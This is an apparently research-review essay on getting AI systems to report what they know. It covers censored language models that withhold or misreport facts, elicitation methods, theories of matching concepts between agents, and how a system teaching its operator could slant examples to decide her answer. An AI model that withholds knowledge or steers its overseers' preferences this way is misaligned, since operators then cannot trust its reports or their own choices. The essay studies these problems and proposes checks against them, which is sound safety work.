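Deliberately planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, so later work turned to models that already withheld information. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models trained by their developers to avoid or misreport certain political topics, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. They prepared 90 questions and a list of more than 1,500 facts that good answers would mention. Over ten attempts at each question, one model gave 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must have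 had them already. No technique removed all the falsehoods. When the researchers showed the models their own answers as another model's, the models identified the false ones nearly as well as an uncensored model did.

*Activation Oracles* tested whether oracles can do more than recover the text in a model's prompt, using models that had learned biographies of 100 fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, yet the oracles could recover some of the other details. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* used secret-word models like those of Cywiński and colleagues to study oracles' blind spots.

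*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a way to change what the model says. During training, the model learns to answer for evaluators ranging from poor to good. In use, it is asked to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If it has learned what better evaluators notice, it might generalize to an evaluator better than any in its training. For the alloys, that evaluator would have to understand a pattern that none of the real evaluators did.

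### How far this is from the alloys

All these experiments involve information that fits easily into words. Bob's mistakes are about sums and cities, and the other secrets are words, instructions, biographical details and historical facts. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to guess. When the secret was the user's gender, the auditor only had to choose between two options. So the experiments show that a model can keep information it doesn't report and that outsiders can often recover it, but not that a reporter can translate from an ontology unlike ours. The models had learned from human writing, so most of that translation was probably unnecessary.

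Mallen and colleagues explain that better tests are hard to build because, when human experts can't answer a question, researchers usually have no correct answers to score the reporter against. They therefore used questions that people can answer, and defined "hard" by measures such as the size of the numbers or how much trouble a language model had.

Retinal photographs would allow a closer test, because hospital records give a patient's sex even though doctors can't see it in the picture. Researchers could train a network to predict heart attacks from the photographs, without giving it anyone's sex. They could then attach a reporter, train it only on questions that doctors can answer by looking, such as whether a blood vessel is leaking, and ask it which of two eyes belongs to a man. A human simulator would be right about half the time, like the ophthalmologists before their lesson. A direct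 translator would do better if the network had learned to represent sex, which the researchers could check with a probe trained on the hospital records. If the probe succeeded and the reporter did no better than chance, the engineer would have good reason to doubt a reporter's answer that the cables would hold.

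## When one agent's concepts can be matched to another's

A reporter can translate between the system and the engineer only if the concepts of one correspond to something in the other. Experiments can check this for one system at a time, but a theorem could show that any two agents who meet certain conditions must have matching concepts. If the engineer and her system met those conditions, her concepts would be enough to specify the pattern, whatever the system had learned.

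*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concepts can be matched to another's. The theorem concerns *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses to explain data but that aren't in the data themselves. A doctor who sees a fever and a rash and suspects measles is using measles as a latent variable.

### Mediation and redundancy

Two hypothetical agents, Alice and Bob, make exactly the same predictions about some data but may explain it with different latent variables. They also agree on how to divide the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice doesn't know what Bob's variable is, but she wants to know whether he could work out hers from it.

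A variable *mediates* between two parts of a system if, once you know it, learning about one part gives you no further information about the other. A variable is *redundant* if you can work it out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that does both a *natural latent*. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. You can measure it anywhere in the container, and once you know it, examining the molecules on one side gives you no further information about those on the other.

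According to the theorem, if Bob's variable B mediates and Alice's variable A is redundant, then B determines A. The proof is short when both conditions hold exactly. Because A is redundant, Alice can calculate it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. Because B mediates, X₁ and X₂ are independent for any given value of B, and so are the two results. But independent quantities can't always agree unless neither of them varies. So A has only one possible value for each value of B.

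Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and then

H(A | B) ≤ ε_med + ε₁ + ε₂.

H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains once B is known. ε_med is the information the two parts, X₁ and X₂, still share once B is known. ε₁ and ε₂ are the uncertainty about A that remains after seeing X₁ or X₂, respectively. If all three errors are small, Bob's variable B nearly determines Alice's variable A.

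### A thousand coin flips

Suppose Alice and Bob draw a coin from a box in which half the coins land heads 30% of the time and the rest 70%. They flip it 1,000 times and treat the first 500 flips and the last 500 as the two parts. The kind of coin mediates, because someone who knows it learns nothing about the last 500 flips from the first 500. It is also redundant for practical purposes, because either set of 500 flips is almost certainly enough to identify it. A 70% coin gives about 350 heads in 500 flips, and the chance of 250 or fewer is below one in a billion billion.

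Bob might think about which mint made the coin rather than which kind it is, with each mint making only one kind. If his variable explains everything the two halves have in common, it also determines which kind of coin they have.

The match is less clean if the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 100%. The two halves then give nearly the same estimate, typically within about three percentage points, but neither reveals the exact bias. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use a cruder variable, whether most of the flips in a batch came up heads. With two batches of 1,000 flips, someone who has seen one batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, mostly because of coins that are close to fair. The bias mediates perfectly, so it too leaves at most 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority. (Their general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice and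 gives 0.12.)

The guarantee holds in only one direction. Two halves of 500 flips share roughly 3.4 bits of information, and the majority accounts for less than one of them, so it doesn't mediate between the halves. An agent with the concept of bias can work out the majority, but the concept of a majority alone isn't enough to work out the bias. *$500 Bounty Problem*, a discussion on LessWrong, makes a similar point about a variable that records roughly whether a coin's bias is above or below 50%.

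How the agents divide the data also matters. Single flips would make poor parts because one flip reveals little about the coin. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping the data into large chunks.

### A feature in only one place

Suppose Alice also has a concept of whether flip 137 came up heads. Only the first half of the data includes that flip. Bob may know that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, which explains everything the halves have in common, but his best guess about flip 137 will still be wrong 30% of the time.

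Wentworth and Lorell prove that, among variables that mediate between the two halves of the data, only redundant ones are guaranteed to follow from whichever mediating variable Bob uses. Bob could use the whole first half of the data as his latent variable. This mediates trivially, since someone who already knows the first half can't learn anything more from it about the second. So if Alice's variable follows from every variable Bob might use, it must follow from the first half alone, and by the same reasoning from the second half alone. Bob might still know about flip 137, for instance because he wrote it down, but Alice can't rely on his knowing it.

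To test which case the alloy pattern resembles, developers could cut a sample from each end of every bar and have the system look for the pattern in each sample separately. If the pattern runs through the whole bar, the results will agree. If it occurs at only one end, only one sample will show it. If the pattern is that the crystals at one end lean the same way as those at the other, neither sample will show it. The theorem gives no guarantee in the last two cases.

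If the results agree, the pattern is redundant, and the remaining question is whether the engineer's concepts mediate, meaning that they explain every resemblance between the two ends of a bar. Her concepts may well fail to do this. Suppose half of all alloys have the pattern, and nothing she knows about an alloy makes the pattern more or less likely. Her view of metals then implies that the two ends should agree about the pattern half the time, but they always agree, so her predictions are off by one bit per alloy.

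So the theorem still allows for a concept gap, but it helps to locate one. If a redundant pattern doesn't follow from the engineer's concepts, those concepts must leave some resemblance between the two ends unexplained. Developers can look for this resemblance without understanding the pattern. They could give a program everything she would record about an alloy and test whether measurements from one end improve its predictions about the other. A clear improvement would mean she is missing something. No improvement would suggest that any pattern shared by both ends follows from what she already knows, though the program might have overlooked the connection.

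Translating the engineer's concepts into the system's terms should be easier. For a reporter to answer questions about cracks, the crack has to be redundant, for example because an inspector and an ultrasound scan would each reveal it, and the system's variables have to mediate. The variables are more likely to mediate if the system predicts better than she does. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Natural Latents* describes this use, in which a person estimates something they care about from an AI's variables without seeing the data. The commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't settle. One example is whether the diamond is still in the vault.

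### Organising everything at once

The theorem on natural latents matches one variable at a time. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is about when two agents will organise a whole body of information in the same way.

Demski (2025), in a review titled *Condensation*, explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Visitors bring one or more questions, and a clerk answers them from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. If two notebooks contain the same fact, the clerk fetches it twice whenever a visitor's questions require both notebooks. Moving that fact to its own notebook, with the tags of both, avoids the duplication.

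In the formal version, each latent variable has a *scope*, the set of items it is about. The variables whose scope includes an item must together be enough to rebuild it. The score for a question about some items is the sum of the information in each variable whose scope overlaps them, not counting what variables with broader scopes already reveal. The score can't be lower than the information in the items. If it equals that minimum for every question, the condensation is *perfect*.

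*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen from that topic's two, "cat" and "dog" for animals or "hammer" and "saw" for tools. Each word carries two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The table compares how many bits must be read per question under three ways of organizing this information.

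| Question about | Minimum | Each word filed separately | Topic filed under all three words | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

An agent reaches the minimum every time only if it files the topic under all three words. So an agent with a perfect score must treat the topic as one thing that concerns all three words.

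Eisenstat's main result generalises this. For each scope, there is a collection made up of the variable assigned to it and all the variables whose scopes contain it. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same items, each agent's collection determines the other's, even though they may divide the information differently between broad and narrow scopes. A weaker version holds when the scores are only close to perfect, with some allowance for information that has leaked into neighbouring scopes.

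Condensation requires both agents to organise their information efficiently, whereas the theorem on natural latents lets Bob use any variable that mediates, however messy. But the condensation result covers many concepts at once. It still doesn't help with a feature that appears in only one item. Two agents will match on everything about that item taken together, because both can rebuild it, but neither needs a separate concept of the feature.

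Demski suggests treating the items as questions the agent wants to answer, rather than as raw observations. On that view, there may be no reason for agents with different interests to have matching concepts. For example, an engineer who asks about strength and price is answering different questions from a system that predicts forty years of wear.

Some information has no perfect condensation. Suppose two people each flip a fair coin and a lamp lights up if the results match. Any two of these three facts determine the third, so answering a question about all three should take only two bits. Storing the facts separately takes three bits, and moving some of the information into a shared notebook would make a question about a single coin take more than the one bit it should. Demski notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

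Eisenstat is looking for looser conditions that more data would meet. He describes an "almost perfect" condensation in his follow-up post, *Research directions in condensation*. If the scopes of its variables are also different enough from one another, two agents' variables should match one to one. Otherwise, a small set of one agent's variables should determine each of the other's. This would still help the engineer, because if five of her yes-or-no concepts determined whether an alloy had the pattern, the full rule would fit in a table of 32 rows. But in Eisenstat's example of an almost perfect condensation, each observation combines the rolls of a few biased dice, and he would like less artificial examples.

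Kirchner has tried the score on small language models. With artificial data containing seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. On a task where the model had to recognise which of 50 words had reappeared, an older method that looks for the main directions of variation did better than the sparse autoencoder. These experiments tested whether the score ranks methods sensibly, but not whether two representations with good scores agree, which is what matters for translation. Kirchner proposes training two autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts.

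### Almost the same predictions

Both theories assume that the agents make the same predictions about the same data, which people and machines rarely do. The difference in data is the smaller problem, because Wentworth and Lorell's theory requires agreement only on some shared part of what the agents observe, such as strength tests that the engineer and the system can both read.

Small differences in prediction are a more serious problem. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell, gives a counterexample to a result they had hoped for. In the example, a line carries messages a million bits long. Alice is almost certain that each message arrives intact, and Bob is almost certain that what arrives is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a chance of one in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. By the usual measure, their predictions are only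 about 50 bits apart. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, so a small difference in prediction can come with a million-bit difference in concepts.

The post suggests a partial repair. The same predictions can support more than one natural latent, but if Alice and Bob construct theirs in a particular way, what the two variables imply about the data differs by only about 100 bits. The post later adds a general guarantee for this construction but calls it mediocre, because the possible error grows with the number of parts in the data. *Natural Latents* says in its discussion that a version of the theory based on the length of computer programs also avoids the problem to some extent.

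One commenter questions whether the counterexample is a problem, because a single decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists divide up their subject. The commenter may be right, but that doesn't help the engineer, because if her predictions are off by one bit per alloy, she and the system are 50 bits apart after 50 alloys.

### A match that nobody can state

A perfect match guarantees that a rule connecting the two sets of concepts exists, but people may not be able to use it. In public-key encryption, for example, the encrypted message and the public key together determine the original text. An eavesdropper who has both therefore has no uncertainty about the text, in the sense these theorems use, but in practice still can't read it. Similarly, the engineer's concepts might determine the pattern through a table with a million rows.

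Wentworth and Lorell accept this limit, saying that agents still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which natural latents. Demski lists as one of condensation's weaknesses that it ignores how much computation is needed. So the theorems can show that the engineer's concepts contain enough information to specify the pattern, but they don't show whether anybody can put that information into a form she can use, which is what the third premise is about.

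### Concepts that only one side has

A guarantee about shared concepts might also seem irrelevant when the problem is a concept that only the system has. A reviewer of *Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the mathematics, describes the theory as picking out a subset of the variables that any model of the world should contain.

Wentworth and Lorell think that subset could be large. Every mediating variable contains at least the information in the natural latent, so a system with limited room to pass information along has a reason to keep only that information. A system that must cope with unreliable inputs has a reason to track whatever many of them reveal. As evidence that concepts converge in practice, they point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have most of the concept before they hear the word.

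If the alloy pattern is a natural latent, this argument makes it surprising that no metallurgist has a concept for it. Metallurgists' instruments may not record the pattern, in which case better instruments might help more than a better description. Or metallurgists may never have had the right alloys to compare. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that a learner can recover hidden concepts from sufficiently varied classes of observations, without assuming what kind of concepts they are. The engineer's 20 approved alloys don't offer that variety because they all have the pattern, but pairs of alloys with and without it would.

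## Whether the operator has a preference to report

Once the engineer learns to pick out alloys that have the pattern, and a reporter she has good reason to trust tells her what the pattern does to a cable, she understands the system's query. She may still have no answer if nothing she wanted beforehand favours one reading over the other. Conversely, someone who can't tell two things apart may still want one and not the other. This bears on the fourth step of the pessimistic argument, which says that an operator who has neither learned the concept nor heard the difference restated can't give an informed answer.

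### Wanting an elm without knowing elms

In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concepts of the two trees were the same, but when he said "elm" he meant elms. If he had ordered an elm and received a beech, the nursery would have made a mistake, even if he never noticed.

Putnam explained this by saying that speakers divide the work of using a language. Most people who buy a gold ring want real gold but can't test for it, so they rely on those who can. He also thought a word could have a definite meaning before any experts existed. In 1750 nobody knew that water was H₂O. If a distant planet had been full of a different liquid that looked and tasted the same, nobody could have told the two apart. Putnam held that "water" on Earth still meant H₂O, because people used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the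 one in their own lakes.

When the engineer handed over 20 alloys and asked for others like them, she may have meant alloys that share whatever actually makes those 20 suitable, in which case the pattern could be part of what she asked for. But the 20 alloys resemble each other in many ways, most of which don't matter. Hacking (2007), in *Putnam's Theory of Natural Kinds and Their Names Is Not the Same*, points out that for Putnam two samples are the same stuff if they agree in important properties, and that importance depends on people's interests. Putnam thought interests might decide whether a single isotope of iron is the same substance as ordinary iron, which is a mixture of isotopes. So the engineer's examples don't settle what she meant on their own, but they might when combined with her interests. If she wants cables that hold, and the pattern is what makes them hold, then she already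 wanted the pattern before anyone knew about it.

This lets her reply to a query she doesn't understand by saying, "Use whichever reading preserves what I was after." The fourth step still holds, because she has answered a question about her aims, which she does understand, and hasn't chosen between the readings. Even so, her reply is much more useful than her "yes" to the data sheet, because it leads the system to act differently depending on what the pattern does.

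The engineer's reply also relies on someone else to fill in what she left out. *Linguistic labor and its division* grounds this kind of reliance in social norms and practices. The ring buyer can draw on some of these by taking the ring to another jeweller, but the engineer can't get a second opinion because only one system can detect the pattern. That system may know more about metal than anyone alive, but it asked her because it was unsure what she wanted. Her reply helps if the system is missing a fact about metal, but leaves the question unanswered if the missing fact is about her.

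### Jade

The history of jade suggests that a word like "water" sometimes doesn't pick out one kind of stuff from the start, contrary to what Putnam assumed. People use "jade" for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, and Putnam thought that Chinese speakers had always applied the word to both. But in the philosopher Joseph LaPorte's account, as summarized in Levy's review *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, Chinese craftsmen worked with nephrite alone for thousands of years before they came across jadeite. They knew nephrite so well that they saw at once that the new stone was a different mineral. Putnam's theory implies that they should have refused to call it jade, but after a period of debate and uncertainty, they decided to call it jade.

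LaPorte, in *Natural kinds and conceptual change*, concludes that such words are vague until somebody has to apply them to a new case. The craftsmen could have decided either way without making a mistake. Gem dealers have decided both ways. They once used "topaz" only for a yellow stone, then later extended it to blue stones with basically the same microstructure. But they kept "ruby" for red stones, excluding stones that differ only in colour.

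Levy isn't convinced by the jade example. People sometimes call koalas bears, and nobody concludes that koalas are a kind of bear. If the Chinese continued to distinguish the two minerals, calling both jade may have been just as loose, and the word may have meant nephrite all along. The craftsmen's debate is some evidence for LaPorte, since they had no answer ready, but people also argue about questions that have answers.

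If LaPorte is right, the craftsmen clearly understood the difference completely and still had no prior view about which side of it they had meant. They understood it far better than the engineer would after an afternoon with labelled photographs. But an order for jade might have had a definite meaning even when the word did not. A customer who wanted a hard green bowl would have been happy with either mineral, while one who wanted a match for her grandmother's nephrite bowl would have wanted nephrite. Asking customers what they wanted the bowl for would therefore have been better than asking what they meant by "jade".

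### One word for several quantities

Aims can be as indefinite as words. Before Newton, for example, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight. Take a three-kilogram rock on the Moon and a one-kilogram rock on Earth. The rock on the Moon has more mass but weighs only half as much, because the Moon's gravity is about a sixth of ours. The philosopher Hartry Field argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that there is no answer to which rock is heavier in the pre-Newtonian sense. People applied the word almost entirely to things on the Earth's surface, where mass and weight go together, so nothing in their usage favoured one meaning over the other. They could still say true things with the word, because a rock with both more mass and more weight than another was definitely heavier.

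Field had argued in 1973 that Newton's own word "mass" had the same problem. In relativity, an object's proper mass *m* stays the same however fast it moves, while its relativistic mass is γ*m*, where

γ = 1 / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

grows with the object's speed *v* and *c* is the speed of light. Field's view, in the summary by the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), is that Newton's word partially referred to both. The trouble is that Newton's mass did several jobs at once, and at high speeds no single quantity does them all. For an object with a proper mass of one kilogram moving at 60% of the speed of light, the formulas of special relativity give these values:

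| Job that Newton's "mass" did | Value in kilograms |
|---|---|
| A property that motion doesn't change | 1 |
| Momentum divided by velocity | 1.25 |
| Force divided by acceleration, for a sideways push | 1.25 |
| Force divided by acceleration, for a push along the direction of motion | 1.95 |

At the Earth's orbital speed, the four values agree to within two parts in a hundred million, so Newton never had a reason to choose among them.

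Other philosophers think that Newton already meant proper mass, the kind that motion doesn't change. Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, cites John Earman's reply to Field that there is strong evidence for this. Rivadulla goes further and argues that proper mass is the only kind of mass in physics and that relativistic mass is a needless invention. Einstein advised against using relativistic mass in a letter of 1948. On Rivadulla's view, the word "mass" never changed its reference. *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* agrees that relativistic mass is unnecessary, but denies that this entitles anyone to identify proper mass with Newton's. That seems right, because modern physicists' reasons for using the word as Rivadulla recommends, though good, come from a theory that Newton didn't have.

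Some philosophers hold that even the most hopeless-looking questions of this kind have true answers that nobody can ever find out. Field calls this view "beyond belief". The dispute makes little difference to the engineer, because even if there is a hidden fact about which reading she meant, neither she nor the system can discover it.

The engineer's two readings are also close together, which makes an indefinite request more likely. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) compares reference to counting coins by weight. If each coin weighs about five grams and the bag weighs 51, it contains ten coins, because the nearest alternatives are much further off. Words also tolerate errors when the things they might refer to are few and far apart, but when those things are crowded together, a slight change in what people believe can change which one a word refers to. The engineer's readings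 agree on most candidates, and examples that fit both are unlikely to single one out.

### When the aim splits in two

The instruction "Use whichever reading preserves what I was after" works only if the engineer was after one thing. Suppose that over forty years, two of every 100 cables with the pattern snap without warning. Of every 100 cables without it, ten crack, but slowly enough for inspectors to find the cracks and replace the cables. The engineer wanted safe cables. In every alloy she had worked with before, the cables that failed least often also gave the most warning, so she never had to ask which of the two she meant by "safe". Her aim is now ambiguous, just as "heavier" could mean having more mass or more weight when one of the rocks being compared is on the Moon.

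The system can report all this in words the operator already knows, so no concept gap remains. But she can still truthfully say that she doesn't know which reading she wanted. Asking the system to preserve her aim won't help, because each reading preserves half of it.

In other cases the aim favours neither reading and the choice doesn't matter. Field borrows the example of a community that develops complex numbers independently and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\", where we call them *i* and −*i*. There is no fact about which of their symbols means our *i*, but swapping the two in any mathematical sentence leaves its truth unchanged, so a translator can pick either. If the pattern made no difference to anything the engineer could ever care about, the system could likewise ignore it and buy the cheaper metal. The choice is hard when she had no preference beforehand but would care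 a great deal about the result.

### Translating a goal into a new picture of the world

An artificial agent can meet the same difficulty without a human asking it questions. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, its new model of the world may not contain atoms as basic objects. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. The agent can't pursue its goal until it works out what the goal means in the new model.

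His proposed method translates the goal by comparing the structure of the two models. Each model has a finite list of states, a table *T* for each action that gives the probability of moving from one state to another, and a table *A* that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The method looks for a mapping φ that converts each state of the new model (number 1) into a probability distribution over the states of the old one (number 0), and a second mapping, φ⁻¹, that goes the other way. A good pair of mappings lets either model stand in for the other. To predict the result of an action in the new model, the agent should be able to translate its state into the old model, predict there, and translate back. In outline, the method chooses the mappings that minimise

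Σ D(*T*₁ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀φ) + D(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ),

plus the same expression with the two models swapped. The sum runs over the agent's actions, and D measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states to which φ assigns it.

De Blanc tried this on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers there are five. The best mapping his program found matched the new ends to the old ends and the new second and fourth squares to the old second and third, and split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other square got 0, which is what most people would expect.

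The result is less reassuring if the agent had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares. De Blanc's mapping then gives the new fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That is sensible if the programmers wanted the agent one step from the right-hand end, but if they wanted it two steps from the left-hand end, the middle square should have got the 1. Both descriptions fit the same square in the old corridor, and no one could tell from the structure of either model which one the programmers had in mind.

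The same thing would happen with the cables. The engineer's old model might have two states, "sound" and "failed", and the new one might have three, "sound", "slowly cracking" and "snapped". If the mapping sends both kinds of failure to "failed", they get the same value. The system then compares 2% with 10% and chooses the pattern. This resolves her dilemma only by giving warnings no value. De Blanc presents the method as an ad hoc start that works only for small models of one type, and he suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. The craftsmen's debate over what to call jadeite is an example of such reinterpretation.

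### Caring about what nobody can see

The engineer may also have a definite preference that her answers don't express. John Wentworth gives an example in his post *The Pointers Problem*. An AI shows someone pictures of two possible worlds and asks which is better. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks the worlds about equally, although they would much prefer the one without the genocide. People can't see most of what they care about, so they can report only their estimates of it. According to *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, an AI that relies entirely on such feedback will treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable. Christiano and colleagues consider this problem closely related to their own.

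The engineer who approved an alloy because its data sheet looked good was like the person with the pictures. She wanted cables that hold, and she said yes because she had a false belief about the alloy, not because she didn't care about cracks. Better information would have changed her answer. But if she has no preference between rare failures and failures that come with warning, more information can't reveal one.

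A system could try to infer the operator's preferences from everything else it knows about her. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than they can show by their actions, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample. It could safely predict that someone who approves bridge cables doesn't want them to crack. Predicting how she would weigh ten slow cracks against two sudden breaks is much riskier if she has never made that kind of choice.

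Some values also refer to things that don't exist. If a person wants to help a ghost find peace, even a better-informed system can't carry out the wish as stated, because there are no ghosts. The system would have to find out what the person would want if they accepted this, and they may never have thought about it.

### What growing awareness leaves open

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose how a reasonable person should adjust on discovering a possibility they had never considered. The probabilities of the old possibilities fall to make room for the new one, but keep their proportions to each other. This is the reverse of ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence rules out some possibilities and the probabilities of the rest rise in proportion.

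Suppose the engineer thinks a cable has a 90% chance of staying sound and a 10% chance of cracking slowly. She then learns that cables can also snap without warning, and gives that a 5% chance. Her other two figures should fall to 85.5% and 9.5%, which keeps their ratio at nine to one. She has to get the 5% from another source, such as test data.

Karni and Vierø also assume that her ranking of gambles over the old outcomes stays the same. If she would have paid a certain amount to halve the risk of slow cracks, she still would. But the theory doesn't determine how bad a sudden break is compared with a slow crack, because that comparison wasn't part of her old preferences. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote a complaint that the economist Kelvin Lancaster made in 1966 about standard consumer theory. Even a complete map of someone's preferences among existing goods, he wrote, gives "absolutely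 no information about the new preference map" once another good appears. They correctly answer that their theory provides some information, but that information concerns the old outcomes and the probabilities.

An earlier version of the theory, by Karni and Vierø, treats discovering a new consequence as a different kind of growth in awareness from discovering a new link between an action and a consequence. If the engineer learns that alloys without the pattern crack, she has discovered a link between a purchase she was considering and an outcome she already dreads, so she can decide using the values she already has. If she learns that cables can fail in a way she had never imagined, those values may not cover it. A system should therefore first try to express the difference between its readings as new links to known consequences, and ask her only about what is left over.

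### Preferences that form while someone learns

Some new outcomes are hard to evaluate even when they are fully described. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and also changes what they care about. Her best-known examples are becoming a parent and the hypothetical case of becoming a vampire. People deciding whether to have a child can't know what parenthood will be like for them, and if they go ahead, they will judge the result by values that parenthood has given them. Paul suggests that they choose based on whether they want to discover who they would become.

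Learning to see a pattern in metal is a much smaller change, and few engineers would change their values because of it. But a month of studying microstructures might give the operator a taste for orderly crystals, just as a wine course can spoil somebody's pleasure in cheap wine. If she then asks for the pattern, her answer will be sincere and informed, but she wouldn't have wanted the pattern without the lessons, so the system will have helped to produce the preference it asked her about.

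Psychologists have found that people often work out their preferences when asked, even when the options are simple. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people compared a bet with a good chance of a small prize to one with a small chance of a large prize. Many chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, although they understood both. Choosing drew their attention to the chance of winning and pricing drew it to the size of the prize, so their ranking depended partly on how the question was asked. Similarly, an engineer might reject the pattern when asked to approve a cable that can snap without warning, but offer to pay extra for it when asked what a lower failure rate is worth.

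Preferences can also form after a choice. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice, and many gave reasons for picking the face they had actually rejected. In a follow-up, people who had accepted a swapped face were more likely to choose it the next time.

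### How a teacher can decide the answer

The danger is greatest when the system that asks the question also teaches the concept. Suppose it has records of 1,000 old cables with the pattern and 1,000 without. At the rates given above, 980 of the cables with the pattern held and 20 snapped, while 900 of the others held and 100 developed cracks that inspectors caught. The system teaches with prototypes, and many cables in each group could serve as prototypes.

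One course could show the operator ten cables that had the pattern and held for forty years, next to ten that lacked it and cracked. She would probably ask for the pattern. She would probably refuse it if the course instead showed her ten cables that had the pattern and snapped over open water, next to ten that lacked it and whose cracks an inspector found in time. Every example in both courses is true, and she would learn to recognise the pattern equally well from either, so both would get full marks on a test of teachability.

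This can happen without anyone intending it. If the system picks ten cables from each group at random, there is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that none of the ten with the pattern snapped, and a 65% chance that at least one of the ten without it cracked. More than half the time (0.82 × 0.65 ≈ 0.53), she would see failures only among the cables without the pattern. She would need to look at about 150 cables with the pattern to have a 95% chance of seeing one that snapped. So the system should use examples to teach her what the pattern looks like, and give her the failure rates as numbers.

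Developers can also check whether the teaching is producing the answer. The strongest check is to have independent teachers choose the examples. Suppose two teachers each train ten engineers, assigned at random. If nine of the first ten want the pattern and only three of the second ten do, the developers should suspect that the teaching influenced the answer, since chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided only about once in 50 times. If the teachers are two copies of the same system, or two systems that learned from the same records, they could slant their examples the same way, and the twenty engineers would then agree because of that slant.

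The description can also make some alloys sound defective if the system always says that they lack a pattern the others have. To check for this, the developers could give half of the engineers the same photographs with the description reversed, so that the disputed alloys have an "open" structure and the approved ones lack it. They could also reverse the order in which the groups appear. Neither change should affect the engineers' answers. This check can't detect a biased selection of examples, because everyone sees the same cables.

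Asking the operator again a month later shows whether her preference lasts. A change of mind would suggest that she has no settled view, so repeating this question is useful even though repeating the original query was not. A stable answer is weaker evidence that she has one, since people in the follow-up to the face experiment kept preferences that the researchers had planted. It would also help to vary the form of the question, asking once for a choice and once for a price.

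Even if the engineer's answer holds up under all this, she may not have had it before the lessons began. That alone is no reason to reject it. The Chinese craftsmen had no prior answer about jadeite either, and they reached one by arguing about it. If an engineer hears both failure rates, thinks about them for a week and decides that she would rather have the warning, she knows what she is choosing between. But if her answer changes with the teacher, the order of the photographs or the wording of the question, it only shows how the teaching affected her and can't settle what the system should do with the 60 alloys.

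## Acting without an informed answer

Teaching, describing and reporting may all fail for some queries, and for others the operator may have no preference to report. The system must still decide what to do about the 60 disputed alloys, and every option has a drawback. It can leave them alone, stay close to what the engineer has already approved, try a few of them out, ask somebody else, or have AI advisers argue the case in front of her.

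### Acting only where the readings agree

The engineer's examples rule out some readings. Learning theorists call the set of readings that remain the *version space*. As long as more than one remains, they disagree about some cases, which make up the region of disagreement. The simplest cautious rule is to act only outside that region.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, built this rule into a framework, known as KWIK, for learners that may answer "I don't know". A KWIK learner can decline to answer a limited number of times, but any answer it does give must be right. The simplest version works for any finite list of hypotheses:

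1. Start with every hypothesis on the list.
2. When a new case arrives, work out what each remaining hypothesis implies about it.
3. If they all agree, give that answer.
4. If they disagree, say "I don't know", receive the true answer, and cross out every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with *n* hypotheses says it at most *n* − 1 times. For example, suppose a bar owner wants to predict fights. One patron starts them, and another prevents them whenever both are present. With ten patrons, there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses about who plays each role, so the owner will say "I don't know" at most 89 times, even though ten people can form 1,024 groups. The guarantee holds even if new cases don't resemble old ones, as when the Soviets start disguising their tanks in the scenario Taylor and colleagues imagine.

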